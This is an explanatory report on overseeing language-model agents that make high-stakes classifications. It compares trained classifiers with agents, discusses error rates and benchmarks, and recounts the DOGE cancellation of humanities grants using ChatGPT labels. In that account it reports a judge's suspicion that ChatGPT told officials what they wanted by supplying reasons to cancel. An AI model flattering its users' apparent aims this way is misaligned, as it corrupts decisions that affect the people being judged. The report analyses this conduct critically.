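# Overseeing and explaining language-model agents that make high-stakes classifications

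## How a language-model agent classifies a case, and how a trained classifier does it

Classification means sorting cases into categories. A lender sorts applications into approve and deny, an insurer sorts claims into pay and investigate, and a mail program sorts messages into spam and not spam. Clerks with rulebooks did this work first, and statistical models trained on past cases took over part of it some decades ago. Language-model agents are the newest way to do it. An agent of this kind is software built around a large language model (the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT) that reads written instructions, looks up records, and then writes down a category and a reason for it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes companies deploying agents at scale, in recruitment and clinical decision support among other functions. Whoever runs such a system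 has to find out how often it errs, explain its decisions to the people they affect, and correct the wrong ones. The difficulty of these tasks depends a good deal on how the system produces its labels.

A classification is high-stakes when the label changes someone's money, care, job, liberty or legal position and the change is hard to undo. For example, if a bank wrongly freezes a small company's account, the company can miss payroll and lose staff for good, even if the bank later apologizes. Misfiling a newsletter is low-stakes because it wastes only a minute of the reader's time.

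Governments define high-stakes uses of AI in roughly the same way. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* has federal agencies ask whether the AI output serves as a principal basis for a decision, and whether that decision has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's employment, credit, housing or safety. Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026, covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. These include decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado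 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Colorado's test seems easier to meet, because a score that a loan officer merely takes into account might materially influence a decision without being a principal basis for it.

Both tests apply to the decision, and the kind of software hardly matters. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025) points out that one language model can both summarise articles and support clinical decisions without any change to the model. No model is therefore low-stakes in itself, because the stakes depend on how the buyer uses it.

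### One customer, two systems

In an invented case, Tarn Valley Imports applies to a bank for a business account, and the bank has to find out whether the owners listed on the form are fronts for someone else. The form lists the director, J. Marsh, as owning 60 per cent and a company called Ostrey Holdings as owning 40 per cent. The applicant has attached a letter from an accountant. The bank uses two labels, Flag and Clear. Flag marks a case for adverse action or scrutiny, which here means the bank won't open the account until an investigator has gone through the file. Clear lets the case pass.

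Suppose first that the bank uses a trained classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to assign one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a numerical score. The bank starts with several thousand old files that investigators have already marked flag or clear. Its analysts choose some facts that they can turn into numbers, called features. Training then searches for a set of weights, one for each feature, that gives high scores to the files investigators flagged and low scores to the rest. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. With three features (a real system would have more), Tarn Valley looks like this:

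| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies standing between the customer and its final owners | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Other companies registered at the same address (yes = 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Other directorships of the director | 36 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Fixed starting value | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 0.7 |

A standard formula converts the total into a score between 0 and 1: 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.67. The score is above the bank's threshold of 0.60, so the classifier labels the case "flag".

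Tarn Valley resembles companies that investigators flagged in the past, mostly because Marsh sits on so many boards, but no term in the sum represents a hidden owner. If Marsh had 20 other directorships instead of 36, the total would fall to −0.1 and the score to 0.48, and the company would get its account. The accountant's letter did not affect the score because the analysts had made no feature for letters.

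From here on, "agent" means a language model that takes several steps on a case, such as looking up records and using tools, before it assigns a label. The bank writes criteria for the agent instead of fitting weights. Criteria are the definitions and rules for deciding which label a case should get. In this example, the agent should flag the customer if a person not named in the application holds 25 per cent or more of it, directly or through other companies, and clear it otherwise. Indirect holdings are calculated by multiplying the shares along the chain. Software gives the model these criteria, the application, the letter and a list of tools, including a search of the company registry.

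The model cannot open the registry itself, so its first output is a request, in a set format, to look up Ostrey Holdings. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The registry lists R. Pell as holding 70 per cent of Ostrey. Seventy per cent of Ostrey's 40 per cent stake is 28 per cent, which is over the limit, and Pell does not appear on the form. But according to the accountant's letter, Pell sold his shares in March, three months earlier. The agent requests Ostrey's filing history, finds no transfer, and accepts the registry's record. It then labels the case "flag" and writes a rationale, the reason an agent gives for its label: "R. Pell holds 28 per cent through Ostrey Holdings and is missing from the application; a letter reports a sale, but the registry shows none."

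Both systems flag Tarn Valley, but for almost entirely different reasons. The company can answer the agent's rationale by producing the signed transfer form, but it can dispute little about the classifier's result except the count of directorships.

### What the differences mean for an overseer

Unlike a language-model agent, a trained classifier holds its rule in its weights. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how online platforms have traditionally built such classifiers to moderate content: policy staff write guidelines, human annotators use them to label examples, and a model is trained on the labels. The trained model contains none of the policy's sentences. Whether an auditor can still interpret the weights depends on the model. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example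 of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a logistic regression that a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can see which variables raise a score. The paper contrasts this with a résumé screener that Amazon built and scrapped. The screener marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges or women's sports, but no single rule inside it contained the bias. Auditors can only examine a model like that by feeding in cases and observing the results.

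An agent's criteria are plain text, so a compliance officer, a judge or Tarn Valley's lawyer can read them. This helps oversight, but it is easy to overrate because the text is only part of the rule. The criteria don't define what counts as "holds" when a registry and a letter disagree, so the model filled the gap from its own weights, which the bank did not train and cannot read. Rystrøm and colleagues class agents as a special case of opaque models for this reason. Palla and colleagues add that occasional misunderstandings used to average out over thousands of labelled examples, whereas a prompt (the text given to the model) has to include every nuance, and that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can be enough to change the output. The effects of a rule can also be hard to see even when its text is clear. A benefits rule that turns away anyone unemployed for more than six months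 reads as neutral, but Rystrøm and colleagues note that it may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

In daily work, the two systems feel most different when a rule changes. Say the bank raises its limit from 25 to 30 per cent. With the agent, someone edits one number and Pell's 28 per cent passes the same afternoon. With the classifier, someone has to relabel the old files under the new limit, then train and test again, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling old data is often impractical. A bank that discovers a bad rule will much prefer the edit. But retraining, being slow and expensive, tends to leave records, such as a dataset, a training run and probably a signature. An edit to a text file may leave none, and Palla and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking prompt changes as an obstacle to auditing. The criteria are also only one part of what this report calls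 the agent configuration: everything that shapes the agent's behaviour apart from the model's weights, including instructions, examples, tools and settings. A change to any part of the configuration can change a label. A label can also change if the outside company that supplies the model replaces the weights, even when the bank's text stays the same.

A trained classifier can only choose from a fixed list of answers. Ours returns flag or clear even when the documents do not settle the matter. An agent produces text, so it can also write that it cannot tell, which might be the best answer in a case like Pell's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises designers in high-stakes fields to prefer an agent that abstains over one that is confidently wrong. But an agent can also write "flag, provisionally" or make up a third label. Then nobody can count the results properly, and downstream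 software may treat the unfamiliar label as a clear. To prevent this, designers usually restrict the final answer to a short list and have ordinary code reject anything else. The list includes deferral, which means passing the case to a person for decision.

The classifier and the agent also give their answers in different forms. The bank can rank a queue by a score such as 0.67, or move the threshold when investigators are short of time, but the score doesn't show an investigator where to start. The agent's rationale does (open the registry, check Pell), but the bank can't rank cases by it. Many builders ask for both. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system in which each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its written reasoning, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. The confidence figure looks like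 a classifier's score, but the language model writes it as it writes any other text, while a classifier calculates its score from weights fitted to past cases. Either number can be badly off, and only a comparison with known outcomes will show by how much. Whether to believe the written reasoning is a separate question, and a harder one to answer.

A trained classifier uses only the evidence it is given, while an agent can look for more. The classifier receives a row of features that analysts picked before Tarn Valley existed. *ACT* (2025) notes that decision trees, a readable kind of classifier, work mostly on tables and cannot directly take in text or images. Larger trained models can take in both, but someone still has to supply them. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority, describes tools as a way for the model to get what it needs without the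 user having to supply it. The agent in the Pell case got the filing history this way. The drawback is that two customers are no longer judged on the same kinds of evidence. If the agent had stopped after its first registry search, it would never have tested the letter, and its rationale might have read just as smoothly.

An overseer therefore has to check the agent's search as well as its answer. This includes what the agent asked for, what came back, and what it never looked for, which the file doesn't show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts this with oversight of conventional systems, which meant judging one output such as a risk score. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them, and some faulty steps look fine, such as a call to a real tool with the wrong parameters or a misreported result. Rystrøm and colleagues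 go further and describe oversight as moving from checking whether single classifications are correct to supervising a process. This seems half right for agents that classify, because the process does need supervision, but the agent still produces a label that can be right or wrong.

The last difference is repeatability. Given the same three features and the same weights, the classifier will return 0.67 today and again two years later, when Tarn Valley's lawyer asks for a rerun. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it commonly draws from those probabilities at random, so the same question can produce different answers (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The variation compounds in an agent, because a different first search brings in different evidence, and the registry may also have changed between runs. One run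 is a sample of what the agent might have done, and a bank that has not saved the steps cannot recover them by running the case again. The variation is useful in one way, since a case flagged in six runs out of ten is good evidence of a close call or a vague criterion. Rerunning the classifier gives no such evidence because its score doesn't change.

### A model call, a workflow and an agent

People use "agent" for at least three different constructions, and a buyer who does not ask which one is meant may get any of them. Simon Willison, a software developer, writes in his post *Building effective agents* that his main complaint about the word is that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition. The post recommends an essay of the same name by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay separates workflows, in which code written in advance sets the order of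 the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and chooses its own tools. The third construction, simpler than both, is a single call to a model.

Tarn Valley's file could go through any of the three. In a single model call, a clerk pastes the criteria, the application, the letter and a registry extract into one prompt, and the model returns a label. The prompt contains everything the model was given about the case. In a workflow, code looks up every corporate shareholder, a first model call extracts names and percentages, code does the multiplication, and a second model call compares the result with the form and writes the label. Every customer goes through the same steps, so the bank can test each step separately, and the arithmetic no longer depends on a language model. But the workflow would have requested Ostrey's filing history only if a programmer had foreseen the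 letter. The agent requested it because of what it had just read, and it may request something else for the next customer. It runs in a loop until it produces a final answer or reaches a turn limit, two of the stopping conditions in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*.

All three constructions take their criteria as text, so the points about wording, editing and variable output apply to each, but only the agent chooses its own evidence. Anthropic says workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks and advises developers to add complexity only when they need it.

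Other definitions of an agent differ. OpenAI excludes single-turn models and sentiment classifiers. Darous quotes the French research institute Inria, which distinguishes agentic AI by its autonomy in action "rather than merely access to information". The Tarn Valley system would not qualify under Inria's definition, since it only reads registries and writes a label, and the bank's ordinary software carries out any refusal. It would qualify if the bank gave it a tool for freezing accounts. The EU's AI Act does not define an agent, though Nannini and colleagues argue that any agent meets the Act's definition of an AI system, and that using one to screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness puts it in the high-risk class. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, finds that legal definitions repeatedly confuse what a model can do with how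 the system around it is built. The quickest test for an overseer is to ask who picks the next step. If a programmer picked it in advance, the product is a workflow, even if it is marketed as an agent.

### Two ways to be wrong

With two labels, the system can make two kinds of error. It can flag a case it should clear, or clear a case it should flag. Suppose the bank runs its system on 100 past customers whose files qualified investigators have carefully labelled. The numbers are invented.

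| | System flags | System clears |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged (20 cases) | 16 | 4 |
| Should be cleared (80 cases) | 8 | 72 |

The false-positive rate is the share of cases flagged among those that should be cleared, here 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. The missed-flag rate, which statisticians call the false-negative rate, is the share of cases cleared among those that should be flagged, here 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent. Each rate's denominator is the total for its own row of the table. Overall accuracy combines the rows, so it can make a useless system look good. The system in the table gets 88 cases out of 100 right. A system that cleared every customer would get 80 right, but its missed-flag rate would be 100 per cent.

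The false-positive rate is also different from the share of flags that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. That share depends on how common hidden owners are. In the table, 8 of the system's 24 flags were wrong, or a third. If only 20 of 1,000 customers had a hidden owner, the same two rates would give 16 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so an investigator would open about six files without a hidden owner for every file with one.

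Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A bank with a trained classifier can lower its threshold from 0.60 to 0.50, which catches more hidden owners but wrongly flags more honest companies. If it has kept the scores of past cases, it can calculate both new error rates before it changes anything. An agent that returns only a label has no threshold to move. The bank can make it stricter by rewriting the criteria, for example by lowering the ownership cutoff from 25 per cent to 20, but it has to run the cases again to measure the effect because it has no scores to calculate it from.

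## Choosing between a trained classifier, written rules and an agent

For part of the Tarn Valley decision, a few lines of ordinary code can replace a classifier or an agent. The code multiplies 70 per cent by 40 per cent and compares the result with 25 per cent, correctly every time and at almost no cost. Deciding whether to believe the accountant's letter is harder. Most high-stakes decisions include both kinds of task, so the choice is usually which parts to give to code, a trained classifier, an agent or a person.

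### Six questions, in order

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can settle the choice before anyone pays for a model. The first question is whether a programmer could write the rule as code. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the two dates, but it can't determine whether a conflict is material. A program that searches for the word "conflict", for instance, will pass every disclosure that contains it. The firm has to split a rule like this into its conditions and decide how to check each one.

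Rhodes found that language models are bad at sorting conditions by whether code can check them. He gave four models 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable by code and Llama 3.1 classed 145. On the rule set of a working agent, all four tended to class conditions as checkable by code when they required judgment. This is the more dangerous mistake, because nobody reviews a judgment that a program has already passed. A language model supplied most of the reference answers, so the error rates are rough, but the gap between 41 and 145 does not depend on those answers.

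When the criteria can't be written as code, the choice depends on how many reliably labelled cases are available. A trained classifier needs thousands of cases that qualified people have labelled under the current criteria, or whose outcome is known. Past decisions often don't qualify. For example, a lender knows which of its borrowers defaulted, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. With only a few hundred good labels, the choice is generally between an agent and a person.

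The choice also depends on how often the criteria change. Monthly changes usually make retraining a classifier impractical, but changes every few years hardly matter. Changes in the criteria are different from changes in the cases. Card thieves constantly invent new tricks, but the definition of an unauthorised payment stays the same, so a steady supply of new labels will keep a classifier up to date.

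The next consideration is the form of the evidence. A trained classifier has a large advantage if the evidence is a table of numbers. Both methods can handle text. If someone has to search for the evidence, as with Ostrey's filing history, the job needs an agent or an investigator, unless a programmer can list every search in advance.

The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does and whether anyone can undo it. Minor, reversible errors justify an inexpensive system. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a classifier's score is valuable because the operator can move the threshold to make the worse error less common. Irreversible errors may justify a second check or a human decision on every adverse label.

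A duty to give reasons can rule out an option that the other considerations favour. The coefficients of a logistic regression show which features raised a score. An agent can cite a document, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the label. One compromise is to have a language model answer the questions in a decision tree.

### A model that takes its policy with each request

OpenAI published direct evidence on this choice in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. The models, 120b and 20b, are named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. Each request contains a policy and the content to classify under it, and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, try it, and rewrite it the same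 day without training a model. Each classification is a single model call that looks nothing up, so the model is not an agent by itself, but an agent that has finished its search faces much the same task.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the scores. In the main test, the model receives several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. This is a severe measure, because a model that is right 86 per cent of the time on each of five unrelated policies will get all five right only 47 per cent of the time (0.86⁵). OpenAI does not give the number of policies per text, so nobody outside the company can convert the scores into an error rate for a single policy.

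| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before the extra training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

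The other two columns show F1 scores on public test sets. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of cases needing a flag that get one (1 minus the missed-flag rate). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The bank's system in the 100-customer example has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80, so its F1 is 0.73.

The extra training on policy labelling raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points on OpenAI's own policies but by under 3 on either public set. OpenAI also wrote the policies and the labels for the main test, so outside results matter. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name exactly which of about 16 rules a conversation had broken. The larger safeguard model found the exact set in 38.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5, a newer general model, in 54.0 per cent. When the team added exceptions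 and conditions that changed the effect of other rules, GPT-5.5 fell to 35.3 per cent and the safeguard model to 2.0 per cent.

When the models judged one rule at a time, with the related exceptions set out beside it, the safeguard model recovered to 42.3 per cent on these harder policies and GPT-5.5 rose to 51.5 per cent. Language models wrote the conversations and voted on the answers, though human experts agreed with more than 90 per cent of the answers they sampled. The lesson for builders is to use code to split up the policy and combine the answers, and to ask a small model for one judgment at a time.

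OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive to run on all content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of OpenAI's total computing.

### How trained classifiers and language models compared in 2026

OpenAI's first limit seems to hold for text with plenty of labels. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared small models from the BERT family, trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models matched or beat the large ones at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. But the tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, don't require a 3,000-word policy.

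With a real policy, the result was reversed. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave models the platform's written policy. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's mixture of automated and human moderation, which flagged no harmless posts but caught only 12 per cent of the harmful ones. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so these figures could be very different in another sample. Bluesky's automated labels come from an outside service, and nobody has tested the models against a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labels made under Bluesky's policy.

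The same study suggests that giving a trained classifier new policy text may not adapt it well. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.24 when the researchers supplied Bluesky's policy, while a general model from the same family scored 0.44. Classifiers built around a fixed list can also miss more harmful content. In *BELLS-O* (2026), OpenAI's conventional moderation classifier caught 46 per cent of harmful examples in the privacy category and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 94 per cent, although the older system was slightly ahead in two of the eleven categories. These rates don't account for false positives, so a model that flagged everything would score 100 per cent.

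Language models are weak at making predictions from tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) put labelled and unlabelled rows into a single prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 and compared its answers with those of eight conventional methods. Claude was the only one whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, and beyond about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common label. They also had to exclude some famous datasets because Claude had memorised them, which they could tell because it named the right category for held-back rows even when the prompt contained no example of that category.

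Claude was deliberately given no tools, because an agent that can run code could train a classifier on the same table and probably do well, but the classifier would then be making the prediction. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers and finds that language models are competitive when labelled examples are extremely scarce. In other cases where they appear to match specialised models, the paper attributes the result to extra information, memorised test data or computation outside the language model.

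Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tried combining a trained classifier with a language model to predict credit-card defaults. They measured the probability that each model would score a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. This was 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling Claude to act like a random forest made no significant difference, but putting the forest's actual score in the prompt raised Claude's result to 0.78. This hybrid identified 49 per cent of defaulters, compared with 37 per cent for the forest alone.

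The forest could probably catch the extra defaulters that the hybrid catches without Claude's help. Repeating the defaulters more often in the forest's training data let it catch 56 per cent of them, with an F1 of 0.54 against the hybrid's 0.52. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ in size, but a lender should still try this before paying for a language model.

For now, a trained classifier is probably the better choice for tables and for text with stable categories and many labels, and a language model when labels are few or the policy is long and likely to change. None of these four comparisons let the language model look for evidence, which is the main reason to use an agent. There still seems to be no fair comparison of an evidence-gathering agent and a well-trained classifier on the same high-stakes cases.

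### A cheap filter in front of an agent

OpenAI reduces the cost of running its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, by running small, fast classifiers first. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes the usual form of this design, which uses two thresholds. If a bank sets them at 0.1 and 0.9, the classifier clears every case below 0.1, flags every case above 0.9, and sends the rest to the expensive model. A cautious bank would remove the upper threshold so that the classifier never flags a customer on its own.

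Filtering events before they reach a language model can save a lot of money. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a computer-security system that receives 422,509 events a day. Simple detectors pick out 4,732 of them, and further merging leaves 85 for a language model. The model calls cost between 7 and 76 cents a day, depending on the model. At the same price per call, sending every event to the model would cost roughly 340 to 3,800 dollars a day.

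The drawback of this design is that the agent never sees the cases the filter wrongly clears. Suppose 200 cases should be flagged. The filter clears 20 of them, and the agent examines the other 180 and clears 9. The system as a whole misses 29, a missed-flag rate of 14.5 per cent, but an operator who measures only the agent will report 5 per cent. Even a perfect agent would not catch the 20 that the filter cleared. Those errors can stay hidden for years, because there is no rationale to check and the customers have no reason to complain.

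Setting the filter to clear less content improves detection but gives the larger model more to check. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a small classifier with a language model about fifty times its size. At one setting, the classifier sends 43 per cent of users' prompts and 35 per cent of chatbot responses to the larger model, and the pair's F1 for unsafe content is 77 per cent on prompts and 65 per cent on responses. A stricter setting raises those scores to 81 and 70 per cent but sends around 60 per cent of the traffic to the larger model, which removes much of the saving.

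*CascadeFilter* (2026) warns that a target for overall accuracy guarantees nothing about the rarer class, so the operator should instead set a limit on the filter's missed-flag rate. In one design from *HydroJEV* (2026), a system for spotting attacks and faults in water networks, a verdict of "harmless" stands only if a separate set of rules agrees. A language model reviews every other case, including any on which the first screen failed to run.

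The operator should also send a random sample of cleared cases to the agent or to a person. The sample has to be large. If a filter clears 10,000 cases and 20 of them are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain one of the 20 on average.

### A classifier that scores, with an agent beside it

Other designs combine a trained classifier with an agent. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) presents a research prototype for credit risk in which a conventional model called XGBoost makes the prediction by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. A further step adjusts the raw score so that it more closely matches a true probability of default, and a standard method called SHAP shows how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The agent layer sends each question to the right component, finds passages in the lending policy, runs read-only database queries and assembles a summary. It can't change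 the score, and a human reviewer makes the decision.

This division is attractive for oversight because a reviewer can see which statements come from the model, which from the policy and which from the database, but there is little evidence that it works. Tiwari trained the scoring model on loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. This was a proper test, but the results were modest, with a false-positive rate of 34 per cent and a missed-flag rate of 35 per cent. The adjusted probabilities were only slightly better than giving every applicant the average default rate.

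The tests of the agent layer were very small. The layer sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component and passed all six database tests, and the best search method put the correct policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. Tiwari ran the whole system on one applicant to check that every part of the summary appeared. No lending officer used the system, so it is unknown whether the assembled evidence leads to better decisions than the score alone.

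### Three cases

The table gives answers to the six questions for three decisions. These are typical answers, and a particular organisation's may differ. Prior authorisation is the approval a health insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment.

| | Card fraud | Prior authorisation | Grant eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can code settle it? | Only simple parts, such as a card reported stolen | Partly: membership, covered treatments | Mostly: deadline, region, income limit |
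| Thousands of good labels? | Yes, from disputed payments | Many old decisions, of doubtful quality | No, a few hundred per round |
| Do the criteria change? | Rarely, though the tricks do | Often, by treatment and plan | Every round |
| Is the evidence unstructured? | Mostly numbers | Clinical notes and letters | A form and a written proposal |
| What does an error cost? | A blocked purchase or a stolen sum | Delayed care, perhaps lasting harm | A lost year of funding |
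| Must someone give reasons? | Briefly | Yes, in detail | Yes |
| Choice | Trained classifier; agent for disputes | Code, then an agent that can approve; a clinician decides refusals | Code, then an agent for the remaining conditions; a person confirms refusals |

Card fraud is the easiest of the three cases to decide. The bank has a fraction of a second to approve or block a payment, so an agent would be too slow, however accurate it was. An agent could still be useful afterwards, when a customer disputes a block and someone has to read messages and receipts.

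In prior authorisation, a classifier trained on an insurer's past decisions will learn from the wrongful refusals among them, even if the insurer has a million decisions to train on. A wrong refusal is usually worse than a wrong approval, so the agent may approve requests by itself, but a clinician has to make every refusal. Wrong approvals cost the insurer money, and it can look for them by checking a sample of approvals.

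The grant-maker might not need an agent. If code settles nine of the ten conditions and the last is whether a project "mainly benefits young people", a programme officer could read a few hundred proposals and judge that condition in a week or two. An agent starts to make sense when there are thousands of proposals, or when checking a claim means searching public records.

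## Writing the criteria and checking that the agent applies them

In March 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created, looked for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, the US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. The endowment's staff had already rated each grant low, medium or high for its connection with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related subjects, or marked it "not applicable". One official, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel in the "not applicable" group. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to keep the whole answer, including the explanation, under 120 characters. ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies that later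 sued, lists among the court exhibits a spreadsheet of 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted in this way.

In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon found in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that Fox had never defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh opened the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" new pavilion, and yes for a project to digitise old Boston Pops concerts, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

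Hardly anyone checked the answers. Fox copied them into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to draw up its final list. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationales showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. In early April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants. McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE cancelled solely because it had marked them as DEI, though the figure seems to include grants that the endowment's own staff had flagged.

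Government lawyers argued in court that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. Fox testified that its answers were only an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected the argument because DOGE had chosen the tool and written the question, and neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT. She wrote that when the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An organisation that wants to call its agent's labels advisory should therefore be able to produce cases in which a person overruled them.

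McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She ordered the government to rescind its termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that it was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal, so anyone relying on the decision should check its current status.

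McMahon held that the government may not cancel grants for the viewpoint it thinks they express, whether or not the DEI labels were accurate. A better definition of DEI would therefore not have made the cancellations lawful. Whoever drafts criteria has to ask first whether the organisation may lawfully sort people on that basis.

### Turning a vague question into criteria

Even for a lawful purpose, Fox's question would have been a poor criterion. "DEI" can mean a hiring policy, a political outlook or any mention of a minority, and he left the choice to ChatGPT. The words "at all" meant that almost any connection would count. ChatGPT had no option to answer that a description was too short to judge. Putting the yes or no before the explanation was also a mistake. A language model writes its text from beginning to end, so unless the version Fox used reasoned before answering, the explanation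 could not affect the answer.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel projects, and had supplied them. Nobody tested this. A simple test would be to ask ChatGPT about each project twice, once whether it relates to DEI and once whether it is unrelated to DEI. If ChatGPT answered yes to both questions about the same project, that would show that the phrasing was affecting its answers.

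The grant-maker in the previous section had one condition that code could not settle, which was that a project must "mainly benefit young people". This is also vague. It gives no ages, and it leaves open whether a course for teachers benefits the young. A usable version might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | More than half of the people who take part in the project, or receive its services directly, will be aged 11 to 25 when it starts. |
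| Include | Pupils in a class, members of a club, callers to an advice line. For a building or a website, the expected users. |
| Exclude | Staff and volunteers who run the project. People who benefit only through someone else. |
| Borderline examples | A coding club for 30 pupils and 10 adults who learn with them: met. A course for 20 teachers who will go on to teach 600 pupils: not met. A skate park open to everyone, with a survey showing that 70 per cent of users at a similar park are aged 11 to 25: met. |
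| Required evidence | Ages and numbers from the proposal or its attachments, with the page. The title and summary are not enough. |
| Cannot decide | Use this label if ages or numbers are missing, or if two documents disagree. Name the missing fact. |

Rewriting the rule forces the foundation to make decisions that the vague version hid. Some trustees may be annoyed that the teachers' course fails, but they can now see the rule and change it. Under the old wording, the model would have decided, possibly differently for two similar courses.

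The borderline examples should come from near the boundary. An after-school club for teenagers would not be a useful example because neither a person nor a model is likely to misclassify it. The evidence requirement would have stopped Fox's review at the start, since he had only summaries. It also lets the foundation have the agent find the two numbers and use ordinary code to do the division.

The label "cannot decide" sends a proposal to a programme officer. An agent can overuse this label, so the foundation should count how often it appears. If 40 per cent of proposals receive it, the application form probably does not ask about age, and adding that question will help more than changing the criteria.

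The foundation should test the draft criteria on people before trying them on a model. Two programme officers should separately label the same 20 old proposals. If they disagree because one misread a table, the draft can stay as it is, but if they disagree about whether a festival's audience "takes part", the draft needs another line. People also change their minds about the right criteria as they see more cases, so a later version may differ for good reasons. The final check should use proposals the officers didn't discuss while drafting, because they will have written the criteria to fit the ones they did.

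### Swapping the definitions

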